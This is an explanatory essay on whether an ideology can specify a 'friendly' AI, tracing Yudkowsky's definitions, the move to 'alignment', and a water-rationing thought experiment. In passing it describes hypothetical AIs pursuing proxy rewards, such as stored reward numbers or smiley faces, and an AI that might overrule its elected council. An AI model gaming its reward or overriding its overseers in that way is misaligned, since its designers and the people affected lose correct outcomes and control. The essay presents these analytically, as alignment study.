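# Can a political or economic ideology specify a "friendly" AI?

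## What "friendly AI" means and how the question of ideology arose

Friendly AI is a very powerful artificial intelligence whose effects are good for humanity. The American writer and AI researcher Eliezer Yudkowsky made the phrase a technical term in 2001, in a book-length document for the Singularity Institute for Artificial Intelligence, a non-profit later renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI). This definition leaves open whom the AI should be good for, in what respect, and by whose judgment. Political and economic ideologies offer answers to these questions. A libertarian might say that a good AI protects liberty and property, while a socialist might say that it ends private control of production. Such an answer can seem to supply the missing description of what the AI should do.

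### The first definition

The phrase "friendly AI" is slightly older than the document. Molloy (2000) posted to a mailing-list thread titled "Why wouldn't friendly AI leave fundies in the dust?" ("fundies" is slang for religious fundamentalists). Whoever wrote that title was already wondering how such a machine would treat people of a particular creed.

In *Creating Friendly AI 1.0*, Yudkowsky (2001) defined "friendly AI" as the production of "human-benefiting, non-human-harming actions" in AI systems advanced enough to make real-world plans in pursuit of goals. The definition covers all systems at or above that threshold, including those far more intelligent than humans, so he ruled out any solution that depends on the machine having limited intelligence or believing something false. He argued that such a solution might work well for a time but would then fail completely.

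He also capitalised the word. "Friendly" described outward behaviour that a human would roughly call friendly, whatever mechanism produced it. A Friendly AI need not have a copy of the human instinct for friendship or be pleasant company.

Yudkowsky wrote that if you ask twenty futurists how a friendly AI should behave, you get twenty answers. He thought some of this disagreement was only apparent, because the futurists were imagining different machines. One might have in mind a system that runs a city's traffic, and another a superintelligence that manages all the matter in the solar system. A perfect system would do whatever suited its job. Other disagreements rest on different beliefs about facts, which evidence could in principle settle. For the rest, he offered the shorthand "the elimination of involuntary pain, death, coercion, and stupidity", but conceded that it would make sense to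 his fellow humans and not to an AI in its infancy.

Yudkowsky's glossary defines a Friendly AI more specifically, as one that does what you ask as long as it hurts nobody else, or as long as you are asking it to alter your own matter, space or property. He called the underlying model "volition-based Friendliness" and assumed it for the rest of the document. The condition about harm to others resembles John Stuart Mill's harm principle. The mention of property would please a libertarian more than a socialist, who could fairly ask who had decided what belongs to whom. Yudkowsky did not offer the entry as a political statement, and he wrote elsewhere in the document that nobody can be that sure of the true nature of ethics. Even so, one sentence of concrete content introduced a political issue.

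### Three problems, one of them political

In 2001 Yudkowsky divided the work of building a friendly AI into three parts. The machine must make particular decisions correctly (content), be able to learn what is correct (acquisition), and want to learn it (structure). He considered only structure unique to the field, and the moral conclusions that people argue over "the icing on the cake". A machine that has only a list of prohibitions keeps any mistakes in the list, but one that can learn and wants to learn may correct its programmers' moral mistakes.

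Yudkowsky (2004), in *Coherent Extrapolated Volition*, divided the work differently, into three problems:

1. Keeping a goal stable in a machine that rewrites itself. A system that improves its own code might change its goal along the way, so the designers need something that survives every rewrite, an "abstract invariant" in his phrase. He thought this relatively straightforward in theory.
2. Choosing something good for the machine to do. He put this midway in difficulty.
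3. Designing a framework for the invariant that does not automatically wipe out the human species. He called this the hard part.

Two examples illustrated the difficulty. Suppose designers build a machine around a reward button, which users press when the machine pleases them. The machine may fill the solar system with ever larger stored numbers representing reward. Or suppose they train a machine to make humans smile, and it ends up with a goal that tiny smiley faces satisfy just as well. In both cases, well-meaning designers built in a measurable stand-in for what they wanted, and the machine was powerful enough to pursue that stand-in until the results had nothing to do with what they wanted.

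An ideology is one possible answer to the problem of choosing something good for an AI to do, and Yudkowsky was impatient with people who wanted to start with that problem. He called arguing about Friendliness "easy, fun, and distracting", and compared it to planning the victory party before the revolution. He reasoned that a designer's intentions are irrelevant to the outcome if nobody can build a machine that carries them out. When people asked him, as they sometimes did, what would happen if al-Qaeda programmers wrote an AI, he replied that tiny copies of the Qur'an would cover the solar system. He added that well-intentioned university researchers with venture capital would cause an equally fatal result and were much more likely to get there first.

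He still thought the choice of content mattered, because a project can fail on its last step as easily as on its first, and he observed that most revolutions that succeed go wrong at that last step. He proposed that the machine should work out what humanity would want if it knew more and had thought for longer, which he called coherent extrapolated volition (CEV). He promised that the starting design "won't mention Democrats or Republicans". He accepted this restraint even if he later discovered that his own philosophy led to pure libertarianism and that he had thrown away his one chance to free humanity. In that case, he said, "the hell with it", since that was still better than being dead.

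The charge of distraction was stronger in 2004 than it is now, because nobody then had a capable general machine to instruct. Today companies offer language models to enormous numbers of people, some of whom ask about taxes or abortion. Developers have to decide how the models should answer, whether or not anyone has solved the other two problems.

### From "friendly" to "aligned"

Researchers kept using the old term until 2014. That spring, in *Why We Need Friendly AI*, Muehlhauser and Bostrom (2014) described the task as encoding human, "or at least humane", values in an AI's utility function. A utility function gives each outcome a number, higher for better, and the agent tries to make that number as high as possible on average. At the time, Luke Muehlhauser ran MIRI and Nick Bostrom directed the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford. They also argued against copying all of one era's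 values into an AI. If the ancient Greeks had built such machines and made their own values the final goal, we would regard the result as a tragedy, because we believe there has been moral progress since then, such as the prohibition of slavery. Presumably our own values are also far from perfect.

By the end of 2014 MIRI had switched from "Friendly AI" to "aligned AI". A contributor to the forum thread *When was the term AI alignment coined* reported that drafts of MIRI's research agenda used the old term on 23 October and the new one by 20 November. Accounts differ on who coined the term. The same contributor remembered the computer scientist Stuart Russell suggesting it to MIRI, but another said Russell had told them in person that he did not coin it. *Who else prefers AI alignment to AI safety*, another forum discussion, traces the term to the longer phrase "the value alignment problem"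 in an essay Russell published in November 2014. Yudkowsky adopted the shorter form in 2015 and the researcher Paul Christiano in 2016. It became the usual name around 2018, when a newsletter and a research forum used it in their titles.

Like "friendly AI", the newer term "AI alignment" leaves open what counts as good. Arbital's *AI alignment*, an entry on a website of explanatory articles about the field, describes the topic as how to develop advanced machine intelligences so that running them "produces good outcomes in the real world". In the entry, "good" is a placeholder for complicated ideas still under debate. The word "alignment" is meant to suggest pointing a rocket in a direction, which requires a destination. Russell wrote, in a passage reproduced in AI Impacts' *Stuart Russell’s description of AI risk* (2017), that human values are at best very difficult to pin down.

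Some researchers use "alignment" more narrowly, to mean that a system tries to do what its operator wants. This definition simplifies the engineering problem, but it moves the choice of goals from the designer to the operator, who may well have an ideology.

### What an ideology consists of

An ideology is a linked set of values, beliefs about how society works, and favoured institutions or policies. Adherents of free-market liberalism, for example, value each person's freedom to live as they choose. They believe that free-market prices are better than officials at directing labour and materials to where people want them. Largely because of that belief, they favour private property, open trade and low taxes. An ideology's programme is the institutions and policies it favours, considered separately from the values behind them.

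Yudkowsky's 2001 document uses an invented case to separate an ideology's values from its factual beliefs. On a distant planet, the side of the road on which people should drive is a violently political issue, and two parties, the Dexters and the Sinisters, fight over it in the legislature. Both want to minimise traffic accidents because they value human life. The Dexters believe that driving on the right minimises accidents, while the Sinisters believe that driving on the left does. A traffic-control AI needs neither ideology. Given the shared value, it can find out which belief is true and direct the cars accordingly.

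Yudkowsky admitted that the case was artificial. He could not think of any interesting issue that people had argued entirely in such terms, and he supposed that the planet's inhabitants would call it a moral question and choose sides partly out of loyalty to their faction. Real ideologies differ in values as well as beliefs, and people can become attached to an institution for its own sake. So a designer who builds on an ideology has to decide which part of it to give the machine. A machine that has the Dexters' value will switch everyone to the left if accident figures show that it is safer, but one that has only their programme will keep everyone on the right regardless.

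### Specification, and how it can fall short

A specification defines what a system should do. It can be an objective to maximise, a set of rules, a written document or a body of training examples. A word such as "friendly" can fail as a specification in different ways, which need different remedies.

A term is vague if it has borderline cases. "Tall" is vague because some men are clearly tall, some clearly are not, and for others, even knowing their exact height doesn't settle the question. A term is ambiguous if it has two or more separate meanings, as "bank" can mean the edge of a river or a place that keeps money. Each meaning may be clear once the listener knows which one the speaker means.

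A term or rule is underdetermined if several incompatible behaviours satisfy it equally well. Yudkowsky pointed out that a thermostat set to 73 degrees Fahrenheit steers a house towards a state that an astronomical number of physical arrangements would fit. Similarly, someone who asks only for a house at 73 degrees has not chosen between shutting the windows and leaving them open while the furnace burns more gas. A more precise temperature would not settle that choice. The owner has to add a requirement about fuel bills or fresh air.

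Resolving vagueness requires setting a boundary, and resolving ambiguity requires choosing a meaning, but resolving underdetermination requires adding requirements. An ideology seems useful for this because it supplies many requirements at once, and its supporters claim that they belong together.

### How a present-day language model gets its behaviour

When Yudkowsky was writing, researchers had begun to model AI systems as rational agents that act to maximise expected value, as *From Turing's Speculations to an Academic Discipline* recounts. Under that approach, a programmer specifies a goal and the machine pursues it. Developers of today's language models train a neural network, a program whose behaviour depends on a vast quantity of adjustable numbers, rather than writing a goal into the code. In the first stage, pre-training, an algorithm repeatedly adjusts these numbers so that the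 network gets better at predicting the next word or word fragment in an enormous body of text. That text includes party manifestos, economics textbooks and arguments on internet forums. The resulting network can continue a socialist pamphlet as easily as a libertarian one, but it does not yet behave like an assistant that answers questions.

Post-training turns it into one. The developers first train the network to imitate sample answers of the kind they want. Then they have it produce several answers to the same request, human raters or another model score the answers, and an algorithm adjusts the network's numbers so that high-scoring answers become more likely. Some developers also write down the conduct they intend. OpenAI calls its document the Model Spec, and Anthropic calls its own a constitution. Raters can follow such a document, another model can score answers against it, or developers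 can include it in the training text. Training pushes the model's behaviour towards the document, but the behaviour may still differ from it. A political outlook can therefore enter through the pre-training text, the sample answers, the raters' scores or the written document, and the developers may have intended only the last of these.

Anyone trying to specify a friendly AI by any of these routes has to determine whether "friendly" has enough content to guide design and, if not, whether an ideology can supply what is missing.

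## What the word "friendly" leaves undecided

If someone calls a neighbour friendly, the setting fills in most of the meaning. He is friendly to the people next door, in small ways, and they can shut the door when they have had enough. The word tells a listener much less about a very powerful AI. The speaker still has to choose:

- whom the AI is good for: its user, its owner, one nation, everyone alive, people not yet born, or animals too;
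- in what respect: what people say they want, what they would want on reflection, their welfare, or their rights;
- compared with what: last year, a world without the AI, or what each person is entitled to;
- over what period;
- how to weigh one person's gain against another's loss;
- who may correct the AI.

### A town's water in a drought

Suppose an AI controls a town's water supply, and the town council, which owns the system, has told the AI to be friendly. The reservoir holds 900 million litres, and on an ordinary day the AI releases 10 million: 5 million to households, 4 million to farms outside the town, and 1 million to the river below the dam, where trout spawn and a village draws its drinking water. At that rate the reservoir will be empty in 90 days. Forecasters expect no rain for 150 days, so the AI can release at most 6 million litres a day if the water is to last.

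An AI friendly only to the townspeople would keep their supply at 5 million litres, give the farms the remaining million and shut off the river, leaving the village with nothing to drink. An AI friendly to everyone in the valley might cut each supply by 40 per cent, to 3 million litres for households, 2.4 million for farms and 0.6 million for the river. If the trout matter for their own sake, the river may need its full million, and people must share the other five. Özkural (2014), in *Godseed*, objected that friendly AI was too centred on human desires, but also warned that power-hungry people would quickly exploit a machine subservient to humans. In the valley, an AI friendly to its owner could end up sending water to the districts that vote for the council's majority.

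The next choice is what the AI should give people. Großmann (2026), in *AI Alignment Is Neither Solvable nor Sufficient*, cites the philosopher Iason Gabriel's list of things an AI might follow: instructions, intentions, preferences, interests and values. These can differ even for one person. Yudkowsky imagined a man called Fred who wants a diamond and asks for box A because he guesses the diamond is inside. It is in box B, so handing him box A follows his instruction but doesn't get him the diamond. Residents who tell the AI to keep their sprinklers on may be making a similar mistake if they wrongly think the reservoir is full. An AI that follows their considered wants probably wouldn't water the lawns, despite their instructions.

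An AI that looks after welfare would put drinking water and the hospital first, whatever anyone asked for. An AI that respects rights might have to put the farms first. If their legal claim to 4 million litres is older than the town's, it would deliver all 4 million to them and leave households and the river to share the remaining 2 million. One person's interests and rights can also conflict. *Towards Bidirectional Human-AI Alignment* (2024) gives the example of a person who has an interest in stealing but no moral right to do it.

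The AI's actions may also change the preferences by which people later judge it, which Großmann calls "performative target shift." After two summers of rationing, residents might come to prefer gravel to grass, and the AI would then be satisfying a preference it had helped to create.

Yudkowsky's 2001 definition requires "non-human-harming actions", but whether the AI's 40 per cent cut harms a farmer depends on what it is compared with. His farm gets less water than last year, and possibly less than it is legally entitled to. Had the AI done nothing, though, the farms would have received 4 million litres a day for 90 days and then none. With the cut, they get 2.4 million litres a day for the whole 150-day season. The total is 360 million litres either way, and the cut may keep their trees alive through the last two months.

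Now suppose there is groundwater under the valley. The AI could spare everyone a cut this summer by pumping 4 million litres a day for 150 days, but those 600 million litres would take forty years to seep back. This is the friendliest plan available if we consider only this summer, but it uses up a reserve that the next generation may need during those forty years.

The date of the judgment matters too. If the AI rations water and heavy rain falls on day 20, the farmers have lost crops for nothing. Großmann argues that people should judge an AI by what it could have known when it acted, as courts do in negligence cases. He imagines an AI in 2000 that invents the transformer, the network design behind today's language models. Its makers would reasonably have called the AI aligned. If transformers later caused severe harm, the AI would count as misaligned under a test based on consequences,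 and he points out that such a test has no obvious cutoff date.

Two ways of weighing people's interests also give different results, even when neither favours anyone because of who they are. Suppose the AI tries to maximise the valley's total income, and a litre of water earns less on a farm than in the town. It can then cut off the farms completely, which saves exactly the missing 4 million litres. Forty farming families lose their livelihoods, while the town's households notice nothing. An AI that tries to minimise the worst individual loss would let the town's lawns die so that no family was ruined.

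Finally, the council faces an election on day 60 and orders the AI to restore normal supply. After two months of rationing, the reservoir holds 540 million litres. If the AI obeys, the water will run out on day 114, 36 days before the expected rain. If it refuses, it overrules the residents' elected council. It could refer the order to a regulator or a public vote, but then someone must have decided that the regulator or the voters outrank the council. If nobody can overrule the AI, it is the residents' master, however kind, which is the philosopher Robert Sparrow's objection to friendly AI.

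Someone could honestly call any of these systems friendly, but the systems would open and close different valves. Better rainfall forecasts would help all of them but would not remove these differences.

### The babysitter and the gunman

Keiper and Schulman (2011) made a similar case in "The Problem with 'Friendly' Artificial Intelligence," published in *The New Atlantis*. Yudkowsky had described a friendly being as one that does what you ask, does not cause involuntary pain, death, bodily alteration or violation of someone's personal environment, and tries to do something about those things when it sees them happening. Keiper and Schulman found this almost identical to the first two of Isaac Asimov's fictional laws of robotics, which forbid a robot to harm humans and require it to obey them. The main difference they saw was that Yudkowsky's machine would want to follow the rules.

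They then imagined such a robot looking after a busy couple's children. A child asks for a bowl of ice cream. Eating it causes no involuntary pain or death, so the robot should apparently say yes. But it knows the risks of fat and sugar, and the risks to children of too little fat. The child may or may not have eaten dinner. He may be so sad that only ice cream will cheer him up. If he starts eating without permission, the robot must decide whether to stop him and how much force to use. Keiper and Schulman concluded that the robot would first have to resolve open questions in medicine, child psychology, parenting and law. The decision is harder still if a child wants to climb a tree, because taking physical risks may be vital to his development.

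The ice cream case is weaker than Keiper and Schulman suggest. Many of the open questions are factual, and the parents could settle others by leaving instructions. Keiper and Schulman also require the robot to guarantee the child's wellbeing, which no human babysitter can do. The facts and instructions would still leave a smaller problem, such as how to weigh a sad child's comfort against a slight risk to his health.

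Their second case is harder to answer. One person holds a gun to another's head and is squeezing the trigger. An armed robot has a split second to act and can stop him only by shooting him. Whether it shoots or does nothing, someone dies involuntarily, and the robot has either caused the death or failed to prevent it. The conflict remains even if the gunman is a police officer, or claims that his victim is about to attack others. It also remains if the victim is a scientist who says he has found a cure for cancer, hasn't shared it and has plainly gone mad. The robot can't decide what to do from a list of bad things when every available action leads to one of them.

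Keiper and Schulman concluded from these cases that adding up the value of outcomes works only for someone who has both great powers of prediction and "certainty and consensus on how one values the different outcomes". Moral inquiry is largely an argument about those values, so a faster computer does not help.

This goes a little too far. Suppose the town's pipes leak half a million litres a day. An AI that calculates where to dig helps the households, the farmers and the trout, however anyone ranks them. Calculation is useful without consensus whenever one plan is better than another by every standard people bring to the decision. In a drought, the AI should find all such improvements first. But once the town has repaired the leaks, the AI must still divide too little water among people who disagree about who should have it, and Keiper and Schulman are right about that part of the problem.

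### The complaint that the term gives no guidance

In *Friendly Artificial Intelligence* (2012), Yudkowsky warned designers against two kinds of error. A philosophical failure is choosing the wrong target, and a technical failure is wrongly assuming that a system will work outside the conditions in which it was tested. In a comment published with the chapter, the philosopher Colin Allen could hardly fault this as a rule of thumb, but he compared it to the stockbroker's platitude "buy low, sell high", which gives no practical advice. "Where should those who want to program 'Friendly AI' begin?" he asked. Engineers, he wrote, choose an existing platform as well as a target, and improve the platform through cycles of testing. An AI that grows out of self-driving cars may carry different risks from one that grows out of military robots.

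Allen wanted a method for building a machine that brings about what is good, so a complete account of what is good would not have satisfied him. The drought raises the opposite difficulty, because an engineer could have an excellent method for making an AI carry out any plan and still not know which plan to give it.

In *Do we need Friendly AI?*, a post on the website of the Foresight Institute, a technology non-profit, the futurist J. Storrs Hall described the people working on friendly AI as trying to redo moral philosophy "from scratch, and get it right this time". He thought moral philosophy was worthwhile but found it silly to expect a solution, especially as the subject gets harder when moral agents include intelligent machines. He preferred to call the problem one of competence. He argued that the designers of American government wanted something that would promote the general welfare,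 but they built a machine that maximises votes and assumed it would do what they wanted. His remedy was to build AI that understands what you want and acts only where it understands the effects.

Hall's remedy deals with some bad outcomes. For example, a machine that knew its limits might refer the ice cream question to the parents. But "what you want" still depends on the first two choices on the list above, which are whose wants count and which kind of wants. Even if the AI in the drought understood every resident, farmer and villager perfectly and could predict the effect of every valve, they would still want incompatible things.

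A third critic wanted to keep the project but drop the label. *Work harder on tabooing "Friendly AI"*, a post on LessWrong, a forum where AI is a frequent topic, asked readers to "taboo" the term, that is, to say what they meant without using it. The writer had found several definitions. The Singularity Institute's website defined a friendly AI as one whose actions are, on the whole, beneficial to humans and humanity. A paper by Stuart Armstrong, Anders Sandberg and Nick Bostrom defined friendly AI as "AI systems designed to be of low risk", and another, by Luke Muehlhauser and Anna Salamon, as "an AI with a stable, desirable utility function".

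The post showed how a shift between definitions can pass for an argument. Armstrong, Sandberg and Bostrom wrote a paper about an "Oracle", an AI that its makers confine to answering questions. They said that anyone who could design a friendly Oracle could most likely design a friendly AI too, and so would not need the confinement. If "friendly" means low-risk, that does not follow, because the confinement may be what keeps the risk low. It makes sense only if "friendly" refers to a safe utility function, which would still be safe without the confinement. One of the three replied that they did mean a system based on a utility function, and that he had written "low risk" because he thought the challenge was to get a superintelligent AI that humanity could survive. He said "all the nice stuff" would be easy to add afterwards.

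Another commenter thought the term existed to make people agree that friendly AI was good before they knew what it meant. Someone replied that some ignorance is unavoidable, and compared the term to "quicksort", a procedure for sorting a list. To know exactly what "quicksort" means is to know how to do it, and by the same reasoning, anyone who knew in enough detail what "Friendly AI" meant would already have the source code.

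A third person correctly objected that "friendly AI" corresponds to the result you want from quicksort, a sorted list, rather than to quicksort itself. But "friendly" is even less well defined than "sorted". Programmers who have never heard of quicksort can agree on what a sorted list is and check any program's output against that description. Nobody has an equivalent check for friendliness, because there is no agreed description of the result, let alone a procedure for producing it.

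The later term "alignment" drew similar complaints. *The Empty Signifier Problem* (2023) describes it as a rhetorical placeholder that few people object to in principle but that lacks a shared definition to put into practice. In *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment* (2026), Ahmed, Birhane and colleagues examined 94 papers on aligning AI with human values and found that most did not define values, relying heavily on "preferences" instead. According to *Strategic Polysemy in AI Discourse* (2026), the word suggests moral harmony to the public while researchers work with much narrower technical measures. Changing the term left the same choices unsettled, which supports the LessWrong writer's advice to state the intended meaning in full.

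### Three accounts of vagueness

A designer who accepts that "friendly" is unclear still needs to know how it is unclear. In *Hard Choices in Artificial Intelligence*, Dobbe, Gilbert and Mintz (2021) compared three philosophical accounts of vagueness and matched each to a way of building AI. They use "vagueness" to mean any lack of agreed categories for deciding whether a system is safe, not only borderline cases. Their standard illustration asks when a heap of sand stops being a heap if someone removes one grain at a time.

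| Account | Where the boundary lies | What it leads a designer to do |
|---|---|---|
| Epistemicism | At one exact grain, though nobody may know which | Learn people's preferences by observing them |
| Ontic incomparabilism | Nowhere in particular; even complete knowledge of the universe would not favour one boundary | Let the people affected reject a design |
| Semantic indeterminism | Wherever a community of speakers agrees to put it | Adopt agreed standards and check that outcomes are fair across groups |

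An epistemicist thinks there is a correct amount of water for each user to get in the drought, and that more information will bring the designer closer to finding it. She might install meters, raise the price and infer how much people value water from how much they still buy. Dobbe and colleagues object that such behaviour is sometimes hard to observe and that observing it can amount to surveillance. The inference can also be wrong, because a farmer who stops buying may need the water badly but be unable to pay.

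According to ontic incomparabilism, there is no common scale for orchards and trout. On this view, the designer makes a political choice whenever she ranks them, so the villagers should be able to reject her ranking. But a refusal only blocks a plan, and the reservoir keeps falling while people look for another. Dobbe and colleagues consider it a major open question whether refusal can lead to a fairer society without other kinds of feedback.

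According to semantic indeterminists, farmers and townspeople may mean different things by "a fair share" without either group being wrong about the facts. The remedy is a common standard, which somebody must write. Dobbe and colleagues think this remedy mostly defers the difficulty. Official rules for AI often defer it by using vague wording that leaves the supplier to work out the precise solution.

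An epistemicist spends money on data, while people who hold the other two accounts spend it on procedures for objecting or agreeing. Dobbe and colleagues argue that more data cannot resolve every case, and they draw on the philosopher Ruth Chang's idea of parity. Two options are on a par when they matter about equally but in very different ways, so neither is better and they are not exactly equal. Chang calls a decision between them a hard choice.

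A utility function cannot represent parity, because any two numbers are either equal or one is larger. Suppose the AI scores saving the orchards and saving the trout at 50 each. One extra crate of apples raises the orchards' score to 50.01, so the AI saves the orchards. A person who found the choice hard would find it just as hard with the extra crate. Whoever writes the function therefore makes the hard choice in advance, perhaps without noticing.

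Dobbe and colleagues want developers to look for hard choices throughout a system's life and to give the people affected a way to dissent. This is better guidance than "be friendly" because a developer can act on it by holding a hearing and recording the objections. But she must still decide whom to invite, and affected animals, such as trout, can't take part.

### What a placeholder can organise

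Defenders of the term have a good answer to some of this. Researchers can work on many of the problems before anyone settles what counts as good. A machine that loses its goal whenever it rewrites its own code is no use to either the farmers or the trout. A designer can study how to keep a goal stable, or how to make a machine accept correction, without specifying the goal. Yudkowsky later used the word "beneficial" as a placeholder for the unspecified goal.

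Yudkowsky drew this distinction between structure and content in 2001. He thought at the time that, with an excellent structure, it might be possible in theory to build a friendly AI with no formal theory of content. The programmers would answer the machine's questions about real and hypothetical decisions, and it would generalise from their answers. Even someone acting on gut instinct might succeed as the teacher.

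He immediately added that this would never happen in practice, because no competent programmer could work out the structure without some "strong, specific ideas" about the content. The machine would also need to start with some idea of which lessons to absorb. In the drought, for example, an AI that asks when it is unsure has to know whom to ask, and the council and the villagers will give different answers. Similarly, someone must have the authority to use an off switch. The last choice on the list, who may correct the AI, is part of the structure and is also political.

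Structural work also doesn't help every goal equally. In *'AI Alignment' Encompasses Competing Technical Priorities*, Jha, Svarc and Bagiński (2026) separate three things that researchers call alignment: doing assigned tasks reliably, not worsening harmful social trends, and not pursuing undesirable effects, above all a takeover. Making a language model less likely to state falsehoods makes it more reliable and may limit misinformation. But it also makes the model more competent, so researchers who fear a takeover may object unless specific countermeasures come with it. People who disagree about which danger matters most can therefore disagree about whether a technical improvement is progress.

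Even so, researchers have organised a good deal of work around the placeholder. A forum post, *AI alignment is a dangerously overloaded term*, proposes separate names for the two halves of alignment. "Aimability" means getting an AI to do what its developer or user intends, good or bad, and "goalcraft" means creating goals that lead to the best outcomes. According to the post, almost all technical work on alignment is about aimability. Such research can give the town a machine that keeps to its assigned plan, reports its uncertainty and stops when the right person tells it to, but the designer can't use it to work out how many litres the farms should get.

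### What the term rules out

The other defence is that even an unclear word has clear cases. We can know that one grain of sand is not a heap without settling how many grains make one. Yudkowsky gives the example of Fred, a hunter-gatherer who has never heard of paperclips, solar systems or artificial intelligence. Fred could not say how a friendly AI should work, but he would still not want anyone to build an AI that filled the solar system with paperclips. People who disagree about property or taxes nearly all reject human extinction, so almost none of them would call a machine that causes it friendly.

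This gives researchers a reason to test for dangerous behaviour, to limit what a system can do by itself and to delay a system whose goals they cannot check. They can do all of that without first agreeing about the good life. If machines could wipe out humanity, preventing that deserves priority over the finer points, because people must survive to go on arguing about water.

A ban on catastrophe, though, leaves too much undecided. A machine that does nothing satisfies it wherever doing nothing is safe. In the drought, doing nothing is unsafe because the reservoir empties on day 90 if the AI leaves the valves as they are. The ban therefore requires some rationing, and it rules out the plan that leaves the village with nothing to drink, unless someone brings water in by lorry. It still permits cutting every supply by 40 per cent, closing the farms or draining the groundwater, as long as everyone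 has enough to drink.

The Oracle paper says the "nice stuff" should be easy once survival is secure. That may be true of the engineering, but the people in the valley would still have to agree on which survivable plan they wanted, and the word "friendly" doesn't help them choose.

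## Why a political system is usually a means and not an end

An ideology would give the town council in the drought something more definite than "be friendly". A free-market liberal might let farms and households buy and sell their shares of the water, expecting the price to direct each litre to where it is most useful. A socialist might have officials allot water by need, expecting that nobody would go thirsty for lack of money. Both recommendations depend on expectations about what will happen. Yudkowsky (2008) argued in *Artificial Intelligence as a Positive and Negative Factor in Global Risk* that building such a recommendation into a powerful AI makes the expectation permanent, along with any mistake in it.

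### The argument

Yudkowsky wrote that many of the people who took up communism in the late nineteenth century were honest and intelligent, and that they did not yet have the Soviet Union as a warning. They expected that labourers would no longer work long, backbreaking hours for little money. They were wrong, but supporters of other political systems reason in much the same way when they expect their own system to make people happy. Yudkowsky concluded that people who cause a huge catastrophe need not be evil or unusually stupid. A programmer who feels sure that his favourite system will bring about utopia is in the same position as those idealists, and his good intentions do not protect him from making the same mistake.

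Yudkowsky's warning named libertarianism alongside communism, and the history of political killing supports applying it to more than one side. A contributor to *Long term risks from ideological fanaticism*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, for example, blamed the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66 largely on fanatical anti-communism.

The argument itself has five steps:

1. Someone who favours a political system predicts that it will have certain results. People will be happier, work fewer hours and own more. If a country adopts the system, these things either happen or they don't.
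2. The same person judges that those results would be better than present conditions.
3. The choice of system comes from the prediction and the judgment together. Someone who changes the prediction may therefore have to change the choice, even though their values stay the same.
4. A truly general AI could revise its predictions as evidence came in.
5. If its programmers have made the system itself the goal, the revised predictions no longer affect what the AI does. It has their decision but no way to go back over the reasoning that produced it.

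Yudkowsky summed up the mistake as "programming means instead of ends". The AI might learn that the system was making people miserable and still go on imposing it, because its goal does not include preventing misery. The programmers also cannot count on the AI to notice their error and ask for better instructions. Elsewhere in the chapter, Yudkowsky pointed out that the code is the AI, so there is no separate AI to review it.

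In one comparison that supports the argument, Charles Babbage, the nineteenth-century designer of mechanical computers, lives before Copernicus, and programmers who think the Sun goes round the Earth somehow build a general AI. The AI could eventually correct their error by inferring the orbits for itself. For this, the programmers would need to understand the mathematics of probability, but not Newton's mechanics.

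The other comparison is with chess. A programmer who wants a machine to play better than she does cannot choose its moves herself, because it would then play only as well as she does. She has to program it to search for winning moves, and she can then predict that it will win even though she can't predict its next move. Similarly, a programmer who wants better government than people can now design would have to describe the results she wants and let the machine search for institutions that would produce them.

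Both comparisons make politics look easier than it is. When Yudkowsky repeated the claim about planetary orbits in *Friendly Artificial Intelligence*, the philosopher Colin Allen replied that it was "facile". He asked whether the same mathematics could discover a "nice" AI and, if not, why not. Planets repeat their orbits and aren't disturbed by being watched, whereas a country tries a political system once, over decades, while wars and harvests also affect how people live. Yudkowsky admitted that happiness is hard to measure. An AI might therefore remain unsure for a long time whether a system was working. That doesn't justify building the system into the AI, because the programmers had even less evidence when they chose it.

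The chess comparison leaves out a larger difficulty, which is that the people in the valley, unlike chess players, do not agree on what counts as a win. A designer who accepts Yudkowsky's argument still has to state the ends, and any short list of principles is likely to leave out things people care about. Yudkowsky's own alternative, coherent extrapolated volition, would have the machine work out the ends from what people would want on reflection.

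### The calculation

*Terminal Values and Instrumental Values*, a blog post by Yudkowsky, sets out the decision theory behind the argument. An ideal decision-maker needs a list of possible actions, a list of possible outcomes, a utility function to score them, and the probability of each outcome given each action. The rule is to choose the option *d* for which this sum is largest:

Σ P(outcome given *d*) × U(outcome)

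For each possible outcome, the decision-maker multiplies its probability by its utility, then adds up the results. The total is the option's expected utility.

In the post's example, a man's sister has pneumonia. He gives her survival a utility of 1 and her death 0. She has a 0.9 chance of living with penicillin and a 0.3 chance without it, so the two options have expected utilities of 0.9 and 0.3, and he gives her the drug. If he came to believe that penicillin caused pneumonia, he would fight to keep it away from her, though his goal would be the same. Penicillin is a means because it has no utility of its own for him and matters only through its effect on her chance of survival.

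A political system that someone wants only for its results is in the same position as the penicillin. Suppose a programmer's favoured system is worth 100 if it works and minus 50 if it fails, and the alternative is worth a sure 20. If she thinks the system has a 0.7 chance of working, it scores

0.7 × 100 + 0.3 × (−50) = 55

and she should choose it. Now suppose evidence comes in that is a little over nine times as likely if the system fails as if it works. The chance of success drops to 0.2, and the score becomes

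0.2 × 100 + 0.8 × (−50) = −20

so she should choose the alternative. An AI with her values and the new evidence would switch. An AI with the system written in would keep it and end up, on average, 40 points worse off.

The two options are equally good when the chance of success is 70/150, or about 0.47. Two people can therefore agree on every value and still support opposite systems. Someone who puts the chance at 0.5 will give the favoured system a score of 25 and support it, while someone who puts it at 0.4 will give it a score of 10 and oppose it. According to the blog post, people who disagree in this way often decide that their opponents must be sociopaths, for example that the other side of an argument about gun control wants to kill people.

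With the same numbers, the ability to learn has value even before any evidence arrives. Suppose an AI could find out for certain whether the system would work before adopting it. Seven times in ten it would learn that the system works and get 100. The other three times it would learn that the system fails and take the certain 20 instead of losing 50. Its average is 76, compared with 55 for a programmer who commits to the system now. The advantage shrinks if the AI can find out only by trying the system on a whole country, and it disappears if nobody can undo the trial.

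Nobody can measure a political system on such a scale, and real machines may not work this way. Bales's *Will AI Avoid Exploitation* examines an argument that sufficiently advanced AI would behave as if it maximised expected utility. Yudkowsky's point doesn't depend on whether AI would behave this way, because a developer can make the same mistake in an ordinary written instruction. "Recommend rent control" gives a language model a policy, whereas "Help tenants find homes they can afford" gives it an aim and leaves it free to consider whether rent control achieves that.

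### A wider ban, and Hanson's reply

In December 2008, while debating the future of AI with the economist Robin Hanson, Yudkowsky listed his positions in a blog post, *What I Think, If Not Why*. He wrote that "the good guys" do not build an AI that values "a bag of things that the programmers think are good ideas", such as libertarianism, socialism or making people happy. He called this the first, last and middle thing he said about friendly AI, and could not understand how anyone had missed it.

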